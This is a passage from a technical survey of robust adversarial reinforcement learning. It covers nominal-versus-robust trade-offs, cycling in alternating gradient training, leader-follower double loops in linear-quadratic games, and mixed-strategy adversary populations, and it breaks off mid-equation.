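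The fraction ρ also changes which policy is best. If attacks bring returns close to their thresholds, the agent switches to a safer action only when the gain in worst-case return exceeds ρ/(1 − ρ) times the loss in nominal return. At ρ = 0.6 this factor is 1.5, so a robot that would lose 2 in nominal return by walking around the ledge does so only if it gains more than 3 in the worst case. If the full-strength adversary reduces every route to the same minimum, no route has a better worst case, and the nominal optimum stays optimal. The method therefore solves a compromise between the nominal and robust problems, with ρ as the weight on the nominal one. On the small grid, with ρ = 0.3, the agent reached the goal again.

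For neural networks, Schott and colleagues replace the optimal adapted policy with a slowly updated copy of the current one. A critic network estimates this copy's return at each attack size. The algorithm finds the largest of 40 candidate sizes that meets the threshold, then draws the actual size at random so that it exceeds that candidate only 1% of the time.

Tests of the method used one robot, HalfCheetah, and three seeds. The agents trained normally for 20 million steps, then under attack for another 30 million. Values of ρ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at a constant attack size were robust mainly near that size. Agents trained at random sizes were robust over a wider range, but the agent with ρ = 0.6 did better than they did under the main attack and kept more of its nominal return.

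These attacks perturbed the agent's observations. Schott and colleagues leave neural-network tests with changed dynamics to future work. They tuned ρ and two size limits using attack sizes that appear in the reported results. They tuned the baselines similarly, but the baselines had fewer parameters to tune, so some of the lead may come from this tuning.

### Is lost nominal return unavoidable?

Policies trained against an adversary often earn less when nothing disturbs them. Let R₀ be the return under the nominal model, π₀ the nominal optimum, π* the robust optimum at the chosen strength and π̂ the policy that training produced. The loss has two parts:

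R₀(π₀) − R₀(π̂) = [R₀(π₀) − R₀(π*)] + [R₀(π*) − R₀(π̂)].

The first bracket is the loss caused by the max-min objective, which no algorithm can avoid. The second is the loss caused by poor optimization. At α = 0.3, the max-min choice at the fork earns the robot 8 instead of 12, so a loss of 4 is unavoidable. If training produces a robot that stands still and earns nothing, the other 8 is lost to poor optimization.

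Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that much of the loss seen in practice comes from the second part. They study attacks on observations and assume that no allowed perturbation changes which action is optimal. One policy is then optimal both with and without the adversary, so the first part is zero. Training against the strongest adversary nevertheless reduced the nominal return by 32% to 72% on four MuJoCo tasks.

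They blame the shape of the objective. The strongest adversary lowers the value of fragile policies so much that deep valleys form between the robust ones, and gradient ascent gets stuck on the wrong side of a valley. In a toy problem with two states, about a third of starting points led to a poor policy this way. Their method, BARPO, uses a milder adversary, which picks the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most instead of the one that lowers its return most. The full version also mixes in the ordinary objective. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest average return under six attacks.

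| Task | PPO, no adversary | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

At the same perturbation size, BARPO beats strongest-adversary training on both nominal return and lowest attacked return in every task. Even without the ordinary objective added, it raised the former by 75% to 156% and the latter by 4% to 209%. If the six attacks come close to the true worst case, the policies in the middle column were not robust optima, and much of their lost return was avoidable.

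The claim that there is no inherent conflict does not carry over to changed dynamics, because the best action often depends on the kernel. In the scalar linear-quadratic game, the exact solution, which has no optimization error, raised the undisturbed cost by up to 24%. The size of the inherent conflict depends on the task. A cart that only has to stop as soon as possible brakes fully whatever its mass, so preparing for 2 kg does not worsen its performance when it is lighter. If the cart should also keep its speed for as long as possible, preparing for 2 kg makes it brake earlier than a light cart needs to, and it loses time whenever it is light.

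Adversarial training sometimes raises the nominal return, as RARL did on HalfCheetah and BARPO did on Hopper. The first bracket is never negative, so such a gain means that ordinary training had not found the nominal optimum.

### Running a strength sweep

A sweep over strengths can reveal both a wrong setting and a failure of training:

1. Write down the plausible errors and convert them into the adversary's units. This gives a target strength.
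2. Choose about five strengths, including zero, the target and at least one value above it. Divide the held-out kernels into a validation group and a test group.
3. Train several seeds at each strength with the same budget. If a curriculum is in use, record the force limit and temperature it reached, because a run that stopped early solved a weaker problem.
4. Freeze every policy and train new adversaries against it at every strength in the sweep, not only its own.
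5. Settle the strength with the validation kernels, then run the test kernels once.

Step 4 produces a table like the one for the fork, with one row per training strength and one column per test strength. If training and measurement were perfect, the policy trained at each strength would have the highest entry in the column for that strength. If training at α = 0.1 had produced the walk, its entry in the α = 0.1 column would be 8, below the 8.75 of the policy trained without an adversary. That comparison would show that training had failed even if nobody knew that 9 was possible.

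| What the sweep shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| the policy holds at its own strength but fails on validation kernels | strength too low, or an adversary that cannot produce those errors |
| nominal return keeps falling with strength while validation returns no longer improve | strength too high |
| all seeds end near the return of doing nothing, and no policy from another strength does better there | task unsolvable at this strength |
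| all seeds end near the return of doing nothing, but a policy from another strength does better there | training failure; try a curriculum or start from the better policy |
| seeds at one strength differ widely in worst-case return | unstable training, or adversaries that missed the worst case for some seeds |

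## Why alternating gradient training fails, and training with a leader and a follower

Even with the right adversary at the right strength, the usual training method of alternating gradient steps may never reach the equilibrium. The smallest game in which it fails has the payoff

f(x, y) = xy.

The agent chooses the number x to raise f, and the adversary chooses y to lower it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The stepping robot's game has the same structure. If x is the probability that the robot takes a short step and p is the probability that a short step succeeds, the robot's return is ½ + 2(x − ½)(p − ½), which depends only on the product of the two differences from ½.

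Suppose both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment:

x′ = x + ηy, y′ = y − ηx.

Then x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step moves the pair further from the equilibrium. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. With a smaller η, the distance grows more slowly, but it still grows.

If the players take turns, the adversary reacts to the agent's new choice, and the adversary's update becomes y′ = y − ηx′. The quantity x² + y² + ηxy never changes, so the players move around a nearly circular ellipse. At η = 0.1, starting from x = 1 and y = 0, one lap takes 63 steps and the distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.98 and 1.03.

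More training doesn't help, because the quality of the final policy depends on where in the cycle training stops. The average of x over many cycles approaches the equilibrium. But Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, notes that many guarantees for learning in games concern such averages or mixtures of past policies, and do not imply that the policies the players actually use converge.

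### Adding curvature and looking ahead

The payoff xy is a straight line in each player's own variable, so nothing slows a player down as it passes the equilibrium. Now charge each player for its distance from zero, which changes the payoff to

xy − κx²/2 + κy²/2.

A simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by (1 − ηκ)² + η². At η = 0.1, this factor is below 1 once the curvature κ exceeds about 0.05, and at κ = 0.1 the distance shrinks 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If the players alternate and take small steps, any positive curvature in one player's payoff is enough for convergence.

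But a penalty centred on the wrong point moves the equilibrium. If the agent is penalised for its distance from x = 1 instead of from zero, the equilibrium moves to x = κ²/(1 + κ²), which is 0.01 at κ = 0.1 and 0.5 at κ = 1. Lowering κ during training removes this bias but also weakens the pull towards the equilibrium. QARL's entropy terms work in a similar way, which may be partly why they help.

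The extragradient method needs no penalty. Each player works out where an ordinary step would take the pair, then moves from its original position using the gradient at that predicted point. For f = xy this gives

x′ = (1 − η²)x + ηy, y′ = (1 − η²)y − ηx,

which is exactly the penalised step with κ = η, but with the equilibrium left in place. Proofs for this method and its relatives usually assume that the players know their full gradients, whereas a robot in a simulator has only noisy estimates.

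One recent driving method uses regularisation for the adversary alone. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the adversary proposes trajectories for the other cars and pays a penalty for departing from natural traffic. Its best reply gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

(probability in natural traffic) × exp(−J/τ),

where J is the driving policy's return and τ is the strength of the penalty. This reply is unique, and it changes smoothly as the driving policy changes. The method also replaces the adversary's policy gradient, which the paper describes as notoriously unstable here, with learning from ranked pairs of trajectories. As in QARL, though, any τ above zero softens the adversary, so even an exact solution need not be the robust optimum.

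### When training destabilises the system

On a physical system, alternating training can fail in worse ways than cycling. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) applied RARL's alternating scheme to linear-quadratic games and found that training can break down in two ways. Sampling noise could not explain the results because the gradients were exact.

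The first is a bad starting controller. Take the scalar game x′ = x + u + w at g = 2, whose Riccati equation gives the equilibrium gain k = 0.758. Suppose training starts from k = 0.1, which stabilises the undisturbed system because x′ = 0.9x. The adversary goes first and learns a disturbance w = ℓx. For ℓ between 0 and 0.1, its payoff from x = 1 is

(1.01 − 4ℓ²)/(1 − (0.9 + ℓ)²).

| Disturbance feedback ℓ | Adversary's payoff |
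|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 |
| 0.09 | 49.1 |
| 0.1 | unbounded |

At ℓ = 0.1 the state does not change. Each step then adds 1.01 to the cost, while the penalty is only 0.04. The gradient points towards ℓ = 0.1 from the start, so a smaller step size only delays the breakdown.

Past that point, the numbers become misleading. At ℓ = 0.2 the true sum is infinite, but the formula above returns −4.05. At ℓ = 0.503 the penalty cancels the cost exactly, so the total is zero while the state grows by 40% per step. Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, warn that in these games a finite cost is no longer a sign of stability.

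Zhang, Hu and Başar's example is the system x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w. Their starting controller, u = 4.6x, shrinks the undisturbed state to 63% of its size at each time step. Training the adversary against this controller led directly to instability, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

Training the agent alone first may not fix this. In the scalar game, the ordinary optimum is a safe starting point only if g is above 1.90.

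The second breakdown can happen even when training starts from a robustly stabilising controller. On the same system, Zhang, Hu and Başar started with u = 6.6x and gave each player 100 updates per turn. The adversary converged to its best reply. The agent then trained against this fixed adversary and destabilised the system, again even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

The scalar game shows how this happens. Start at g = 2 with k = 1.21, just inside the robustly stabilising interval, which ends at 1.214. The adversary's best reply is w = −0.61x, for which it pays a penalty of 4w², or about 1.5x², at every step. While the adversary stays frozen, the agent's cost per step is therefore

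x² + u² − 1.5x² = u² − 0.5x².

The agent now benefits from a large state. By playing u = 0.61x, it cancels the disturbance, keeps the state constant and gains 0.12x² at every step forever. Gradient descent on k leads to this policy. Instead of controlling the system, the agent exploits an opponent that would respond differently if its policy were not fixed.

According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, an overly strong adversary can also bias the training data and even make the policy less robust when the system is hard to stabilise.

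### The double loop

Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to treat the two players differently:

1. Freeze the agent and train the adversary, starting from zero disturbance, until it reaches its best reply.
2. Update the agent once.
3. Return to step 1.

The agent's update is a natural gradient step, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the state's correlation matrix. They prove that if the first controller is robustly stabilising and the step size is at most

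1/(2‖R + BᵀP̃B‖),

then every later controller is robustly stabilising too. Here P̃ is the bracketed matrix in the Riccati equation for a fixed controller. Step 1 therefore always has a finite answer. The agent converges to the equilibrium controller at a rate of 1/N after N updates, and within each round the adversary's error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

On the scalar game at g = 2, starting from k = 0.6 and always taking the largest step that the theorem allows, the double loop gives:

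| Agent updates | Feedback gain k | Adversary's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.767 |
| 2 | 0.7598 | 1.7583 |
| 3 | 0.7583 | 1.7583 |

Versions that need less computation sometimes work too. In simulations from robustly stabilising starting points, taking one adversary step per agent step worked well, and so did taking simultaneous steps in most cases. But some runs with several adversary steps per agent step failed from equally good starting points. Zhang, Hu and Başar leave open which starting conditions these versions need.

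They also suggest repairing a bad start by lowering the controller's disturbance gain before introducing any adversary. Starting from u = 4.6x, which had failed, they estimated the slope of the gain from small changes in the controller and followed it down until the controller was robustly stabilising. One-step alternation then reached the equilibrium quickly. The repair needs a reliable way to measure the disturbance gain, and it is not proven to succeed.

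In the double loop the agent leads and the adversary follows. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) had earlier let the adversary lead, and proved that the average squared size of its projected gradient falls at a rate of 1/t. The proof projects the adversary's policy back onto a safe set after each step, so the designer must know that set. Bu and colleagues removed the projection and showed that either player can lead, given a suitable start. If the leader takes natural gradient steps, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, though it shrinks more slowly at first. With a quasi-Newton method, which also uses curvature, convergence is quadratic, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step near the solution.

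The choice of leader affects whether the designer needs a robustly stabilising controller to begin training and whether training can safely stop early. When the adversary leads, it can usually start with no disturbance, so the designer doesn't have to find a robustly stabilising controller first. But the intermediate controllers may not be robustly stabilising. At g = 1.5, for example, the agent's first reply is the ordinary optimum, which is not. When the agent leads, every controller it passes through is robustly stabilising, so training can stop at any time.

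These methods require exact gradients or a known model. Zhang and colleagues, in the paper on derivative-free optimisation cited earlier, study what can be learned from simulated runs alone. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) covers unknown dynamics and bounds the regret the players accumulate while learning.

### The leader's gradient

In the robust problem, max over π of min over P, the agent first commits to a policy and the adversary then responds optimally. This makes the problem a Stackelberg game, with the agent as leader and the adversary as follower.

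Let θ be the agent's parameters, ψ the adversary's, J(θ, ψ) the agent's return and r(θ) the adversary's best reply. The leader maximises J(θ, r(θ)), and by the chain rule its gradient is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (dr/dθ)ᵀ ∂J/∂ψ.

Ordinary policy gradient methods compute only the first term. The second term accounts for how the adversary changes its reply when the agent changes its policy.

To find dr/dθ, suppose the adversary minimises a loss h(θ, ψ). At its best reply, ∂h/∂ψ = 0. This must remain true as θ changes, so

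∂²h/∂ψ∂θ + (∂²h/∂ψ²)(dr/dθ) = 0,

and therefore dr/dθ = −(∂²h/∂ψ²)⁻¹ ∂²h/∂ψ∂θ. The second term of the leader's gradient thus requires second derivatives of the adversary's loss.

The leader can often ignore the second term. In a zero-sum game h is J itself, so ∂J/∂ψ = 0 at the best reply and the term vanishes. For linear-quadratic games, Bu and colleagues prove a version of Danskin's theorem, which says that when the follower has exactly one best reply, the leader's true gradient is the ordinary gradient evaluated at that reply. The double loop therefore doesn't need second derivatives.

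If the adversary has not finished training, the term matters. Let J = xy + κy²/2, so that the adversary's best reply is y = −x/κ and the leader's true slope is −x/κ. The ordinary gradient is y, which may even have the wrong sign if the adversary lags behind. With the second term, the gradient becomes

y − (x + κy)/κ = −x/κ,

which is correct whatever the adversary is currently doing.

Another difficulty is that the worst-case return may have no gradient where two replies are equally good for the adversary. If the stepping robot can have only two masses, its worst-case return is the smaller of x and 1 − x, which has a kink at x = ½, where both masses do the same harm. The double loop still converges if its steps shrink. At x = 0.9 the light mass does more harm, so steps of 0.1 bring x down to 0.5, and x then stays within one step of that value. This game has no saddle point, so alternating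 methods have no equilibrium to find, but a leader that moves slowly against a fully trained follower reaches the robust optimum among stationary policies.

### An adversary that keeps the task solvable

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, use the full leader's gradient and also change what the adversary wants. Their adversary maximises

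c × (−agent's return) + (1 − c) × (best return any agent could earn against this adversary),

with a weight c between 0 and 1. At c = 1 this is the usual zero-sum adversary. At c = ½ it maximises the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. At c = 0 it ignores the agent and makes the task as easy as it can.

Suppose the adversary controls the conditions at the robot's fork, and the returns are:

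| Conditions | Ledge | Walk around |
|---|---|---|
| clear | 10 | 8 |
| ice on the ledge | 0 | 8 |
| landslide on both routes | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum adversary can choose the landslide every time, and then the agent has nothing to learn from. A regret-maximising adversary avoids the landslide, because no agent could do better under it and so the regret is zero. It chooses ice when the agent takes the ledge, for a regret of 8, and clear conditions when the agent walks, for a regret of 2. The agent then earns 0 on the ledge and 8 on the walk, so it learns to walk.

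The new objective also changes the problem, and a leader that anticipates its adversary can exploit the change. Suppose one gait earns 3 on ice and 6 on carpet, and a second earns 4 on ice and 8 on carpet. The first gait has a regret of 1 on ice and 2 on carpet, so the adversary chooses carpet and the agent earns 6. The second has zero regret on both floors, which leaves the adversary indifferent, and Huang and colleagues' definition of the equilibrium then counts the lower return, 4. An agent that must commit to one gait therefore chooses the first, although the second is better on both floors. An agent that can randomise gives up much less, because it can use the worse gait only rarely and still make the adversary choose carpet.

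Each round of their algorithm has four parts:

1. Run the agent and an "oracle" agent separately against the current adversary.
2. Update the agent with an estimate of the full leader's gradient.
3. Update the adversary by one step on its weighted objective.
4. Train the oracle in the new conditions until it stops improving, so that its return estimates the best possible one.

The algorithm can also set c automatically. It searches for the weight that gives the largest improvement in whichever of the adversary's two terms improves less, then smooths the result over time.

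Computing dr/dθ requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which may have no inverse, so Huang and colleagues add λ times the identity matrix to it. For f = xy, where the second derivative is zero, the leader's step becomes x′ = x + η(y − x/λ). The correction acts like a curvature of 1/λ in the agent's payoff. At η = 0.1, simultaneous steps converge for any λ between about 0.05 and 10. As λ grows further, the correction fades, leaving the ordinary gradient.

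Huang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with five seeds each and 48 test episodes per policy. In the first, a car had to merge onto a highway while the adversary set the aggressiveness of another car. When a zero-sum adversary received three updates for each of the agent's, it learned to block the lane within about 20 iterations, and the agent's reward stayed at the lowest possible value for the rest of training. With c = ½, the agent learned to merge and then immediately move to the far lane. When they varied the other car's aggressiveness from 0 to 10, the agent's mean reward was well above the baselines' and differed less between runs.

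The second task was LunarLander, a simulated landing in which the adversary delayed the agent's commands by up to 10 steps. The delay could change at every step in training but stayed fixed within each test episode. The method did best at delays of 0 to 3 steps. At delays longer than 4 steps, every method scored too low for a useful comparison. Setting the weight c to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, and automatic tuning came close. Agents trained with c = 0 were fragile, and those trained with c = 0.6 or 1 were overcautious.

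Most of these comparisons change the objective and the learning rule together, but one test on LunarLander holds c at ½ and varies only the learning rule. In that test, using the leader's full gradient made training steadier and performance less variable than either ordinary alternation or extra adversary updates did. This is useful evidence that the second-order term helps, though it comes from one task with an adversary that is not zero-sum, a setting where, in theory, the term should matter.

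The method requires a lot of computation. The matrix of second derivatives has n² entries for n policy parameters, or 100 million for a small network with 10,000 parameters, and the oracle is a third agent to train. Huang and colleagues suggest approximations but leave them to future work. The method is also proven to converge only locally. If training starts close enough to a point where the leader's total gradient is zero and its curvature is negative, it converges to that point, even though there may be a better solution elsewhere.

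### Convergence beyond linear systems

Several papers had claimed that, for robust Markov decision processes with finitely many states and any compact uncertainty set, a double-loop gradient method stops only at global robust optima. In each iteration, the inner loop finds the exact worst kernel for the current policy, then the agent takes a gradient step against that kernel and projects the result back onto the set of valid policies.

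Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, refute the claim, which Kitamura had helped make in an earlier paper. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible kernels, with γ = 0.9. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always taking the first action and 0.505 for always taking the second. Yet any small change to the second policy raises its cost under at least one of the two kernels. A double loop that starts at the second policy with a small step size η never moves any action probability by more than 3η.

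A better step rule can't solve this in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy can be NP-hard for a finite set of kernels, although the gradient at each policy is easy to compute. The stepping robot example did not have this difficulty because a single probability determines the robot's policy.

The guarantee holds if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state and either every policy has a unique worst-case kernel or every policy has a robust action-value function. This function gives the worst-case return of each action in each state, and it exists for sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets. Suitable regularisation also restores the guarantee, much as curvature stopped the players circling in f = xy. Whether the guarantee holds for s-rectangular sets in general, which include the one RARL's adversary produces,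 is an open question. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* repeats an earlier result that a double loop whose inner error shrinks needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations for rectangular sets. After Kitamura and colleagues' work, the s-rectangular part of that result needs a new proof.

Zhang's algorithm has the best recent guarantee for two players who learn from experience at the same time. Each player sees the states, its own actions and its own rewards, but not what its opponent does. The algorithm adds a penalty of −Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of action i, to keep a player from ruling out any action too early. It changes its value estimates only after the players have visited every state, and reduces the penalty more slowly when those estimates lag behind. The duality gap of the current policies falls roughly as t^(−1/4) after t steps, so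 halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. The previous best rate in the same setting was slightly worse than t^(−1/9), so halving the gap took over 500 times as many steps.

Zhang's proof assumes that the players reach every state from every other state in a bounded expected time, whatever stationary policies they use. The robot at the fork violates this assumption because a policy that always takes the ledge never visits the path around it.

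Continuous states bring further problems. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard value learning can diverge in robust problems even when the value function is linear in a set of features. One earlier proof rules out divergence by assuming that no kernel in the set makes any next state more than 1/γ times as likely as the nominal model does. At γ = 0.99, a kernel can therefore raise a next state's probability to at most about 1% above its nominal value.

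Their own method drops this restriction by having the adversary mix a finite number of given kernels, such as simulators with different masses. The mixing weights may depend on the state. The method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the optimum, not counting the error in approximating the value function. This is the best possible dependence on ε up to logarithmic factors. The method also applies to zero-sum games, but the agent must have finitely many actions, which excludes continuous motor torques.

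*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) does allow continuous actions. With exact gradients, its double loop reduces the error by a constant factor per update. With sampled gradients, the double loop requires about 1/ε² samples according to the abstract, but 1/ε³ according to the body of the paper, and the guarantee there covers the average over training. A second method, which updates a whole population of parameter settings, has a guarantee for the final result. The double-loop proof requires that the policies and dynamics are smooth, that the kernel changes by a limited amount between adversary updates, and that a small gradient always means the value is close to the best achievable.

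Neural networks break most of these assumptions:

| What the proofs assume | What happens with neural networks |
|---|---|
| the first controller is robustly stabilising | the Riccati test applies to linear controllers on linear systems, so the designer cannot use it to check the start |
| the adversary finds its best reply | gradient training may stop at a poor local solution |
| the best reply is unique | on a symmetric robot, a push from the left and one from the right can do equal harm |
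| each state has its own action probabilities | states share weights, so improving the policy in one state can worsen it in another |
| a small gradient means a nearly optimal policy | a flat region or a poor local optimum also has a small gradient |

Huang and colleagues add that the return is generally neither concave in the agent's weights nor convex in the adversary's, so the value of the game can depend on which player moves first, even when the underlying game has a saddle point. Training the adversary longer between agent updates brings the procedure closer to the double loop, but it doesn't give the return the missing concavity or convexity.

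Designers can check for cycling by saving policies throughout training and testing each one against newly trained adversaries. When training circles the equilibrium of f = xy, the agent passes close to x = 0 twice per lap, so one of the saved policies may be nearly optimal even if the last one is not.

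## Training against mixtures and populations of adversaries

A game between two neural networks may have no saddle point for training to find. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, describe a robot that walks east while an adversary makes the wind blow from the north or the south. To put numbers on this, let the robot choose a lean a, from −1 (fully south) to 1 (fully north), and let the adversary choose a wind w, from −1 (strongest from the south) to 1 (strongest from the north). The robot's return is

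1 − (w − a)²/4.

A robot that leans exactly into the wind earns 1. The adversary's best reply is to reverse the wind, and if the robot follows, the adversary reverses it again. The most the robot can guarantee by committing first is ¾, which it gets by standing upright, but if the adversary commits first, the robot can match the wind and earn 1. The duality gap is therefore ¼, so no single lean and single wind form a saddle point.

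The gap closes if the adversary can use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over strategies. Suppose it draws the strongest north wind or the strongest south wind with equal probability before each episode. The robot's average return is then ¾ − a²/4, so standing upright is its best reply. No wind harms an upright robot more than these two, so neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

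The usual theorem for the existence of an equilibrium in single strategies requires a return that is concave in the agent's parameters and convex in the adversary's. In the wind game the return is not convex in the adversary's parameters, and with neural networks it generally meets neither condition. Mixed strategies avoid the problem because the average return is linear in each player's probabilities, whatever the networks compute. A mixed equilibrium therefore exists whenever the weights are bounded and the return is continuous in them. *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018) uses the same idea to train pairs of networks in which one generates data and the other classifies data as real or generated.

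### Randomness within an episode and between episodes

An adversary network that outputs random actions is not playing this kind of mixed strategy because, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, the standard Gaussian policy can only randomise step by step. If the wind blows from a new random side at each of 100 steps, most pushes cancel and the net push is typically about 10 steps' worth. If it blows from the same randomly chosen side throughout, the net push is 100 steps' worth. A robot trained against the Gaussian policy learns to lean against the average wind when the noise is small, and learns that the wind cancels out when the noise is large.

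The timing also affects what the agent can learn. The stepping robot, for example, benefits from memory only if its mass stays the same for the whole episode.

An agent with memory doesn't need to draw a policy at random at the start. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that every distribution over deterministic policies with memory is equivalent to a single policy that randomises its actions. For example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between always taking short steps and always taking long ones behaves like a robot that chooses its first step at random and then repeats it. A stationary policy can't do this because it doesn't remember the first step.

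### A game that solves the fixed-kernel problem

Let the adversary choose a distribution β over the uncertainty set 𝒫, draw one kernel from it before each episode, and keep that kernel until the episode ends. For finite states and actions, discounted returns and any compact 𝒫,

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) = min over β of max over π of E_{P∼β} R(π, P),

where π ranges over all policies with memory. The left side is the robust optimum against a fixed, unknown kernel.

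The right side can't be smaller, because a policy's average return over kernels is never below its minimum. For the other direction, start with finitely many kernels P₁, …, P_m and call the robust optimum v. Each policy gives a point with m coordinates, its returns under the m kernels. These points form a convex set, because the agent can toss a coin between two policies and a single policy with memory can reproduce the result. No point has all its coordinates above v, since that policy would beat the robust optimum. A hyperplane therefore separates the convex set from the region where every coordinate exceeds v. Its coefficients cannot be negative, and after scaling they add up to 1. They are the distribution β we need:

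Σᵢ βᵢ R(π, Pᵢ) ≤ v for every policy π.

For an infinite compact set of kernels, Grand-Clément proves that the return is continuous in the policy and the kernel together, and that the set of policies with memory is compact. A small change in the kernel therefore changes the returns of all policies by a small amount, so a fine enough finite grid of kernels approximates both sides of the equation to any desired accuracy.

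Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the result for finitely many processes and a fixed horizon. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis had earlier studied worst-case distributions in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014), for episodes with geometrically distributed length, which is equivalent to discounting. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the adversary must choose from a restricted infinite family, such as products of Dirichlet distributions. The argument above doesn't cover this case, because a mixture of two members of such a family may lie outside it.

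The stepping robot provides a check. If the heavy mass has probability b, the best reply is to guess the likelier mass on the first stride and use the right step from then on, which earns

γ[max(b, 1 − b) + γ²/(1 − γ²)].

The adversary minimises this by choosing b = ½. At γ = 0.9 the minimum is 4.29, the same as the guarantee of the policy that takes its first step at random and then adapts.

The proof doesn't use rectangularity, because the adversary never combines parts of different kernels. In the two-state system with a shared probability q, the agent declined to run the system and took a guaranteed 3 when the kernel could change during an episode. When q is drawn once per episode, running the system is worth 4.99, so the agent runs it.

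### The price is a harder best reply

The agent now has to plan without knowing which kernel it faces. It can keep a belief bᵢ for each kernel and, after moving from s to s′ under action a, multiply each bᵢ by Pᵢ(s, a, s′) and rescale the beliefs to sum to 1. The state and the beliefs together form an ordinary decision process, but the beliefs vary continuously. Planning over histories is no easier, because with ten states and two actions, a single starting state leads to up to 3.2 million histories after five steps. Finding the best policy with memory is already NP-hard for two kernels, so using the game doesn't make the problem easy in general.

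Even the exact worst distribution doesn't identify the robust policy. At b = ½ the stepping robot has two deterministic best replies. One starts with a short step and the other with a long step, and both then adapt. Each guarantees only 3.84, because the adversary can choose the mass for which the first step fails. The robot has to mix them to guarantee 4.29. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the same point for any finite set of policies, several of which can be best replies to the worst distribution.

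A cutting-plane method can search for the worst distribution over kernels. It uses regret instead of return so that the adversary gains nothing by making the task impossible. Each round takes a distribution near the centre of those still under consideration, computes the agent's best reply, and uses that reply's regret under each kernel to discard distributions that cannot be the worst. With high probability a cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume, so after 20 cuts at most 0.03% is left. The method needs an exact or nearly exact best reply in every round.

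In experiments with 16 random processes and a horizon of five steps, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best reply to a uniform distribution. For an infinite set of processes with five states and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the policy and the distribution were both trained by gradients. This policy was the most robust across six test distributions, though the method has no guarantee for infinite sets.

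Domain randomisation instead trains the agent on masses, frictions and other parameters drawn from a range the designer fixes. The worst distribution need not be uniform. For a choice between two slot machines at γ = 0.9, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the worst distribution of each machine's winning probability was roughly Beta(0.8, 0.8), which favours values near 0 and 1.

### Sampling network weights with noise

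In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) look for a mixed equilibrium over network weights. Their method, MixedNE-LD, simplifies an algorithm of Hsieh and colleagues in which each player keeps a probability density over all weight vectors. In every round, each player multiplies the density at each vector by exp(η × payoff), where the payoff is that vector's average result against the opponent's current density. If the density starts uniform, it stays proportional to exp(η × total payoff so far).

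Hsieh and colleagues prove that the average of these densities over T rounds comes within order 1/√T of the equilibrium value. With exact derivatives and a look-ahead step like the one in the extragradient method, the error falls as 1/T. A computer can't store such a density for a neural network, but it can draw approximate samples with Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps.

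MixedNE-LD turns this into a procedure for one agent network with weights θ and one adversary network with weights ω:

1. Save the current weights θ_t and ω_t.
2. Take K noisy gradient steps for the agent against the saved adversary, and K for the adversary against the saved agent.
3. Keep a running average of each player's weights during these steps.
4. Move θ_t and ω_t part of the way towards the two averages, and repeat.
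5. At the end, return the last θ and ω.

The practical algorithm thus returns one policy instead of a distribution and trains against the current opponent instead of all past ones. Averaging weights can also destroy a mixed strategy. In Tessler and colleagues' squared-action example, tossing a coin between the actions 1 and −1 beats any single action, but the average of the two is 0, which guarantees nothing. Kamalaruban and colleagues acknowledge that using the mean is an approximation and say they want more stable training, not a better kind of equilibrium.

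Their theory supports that narrower aim. In the game

f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω,

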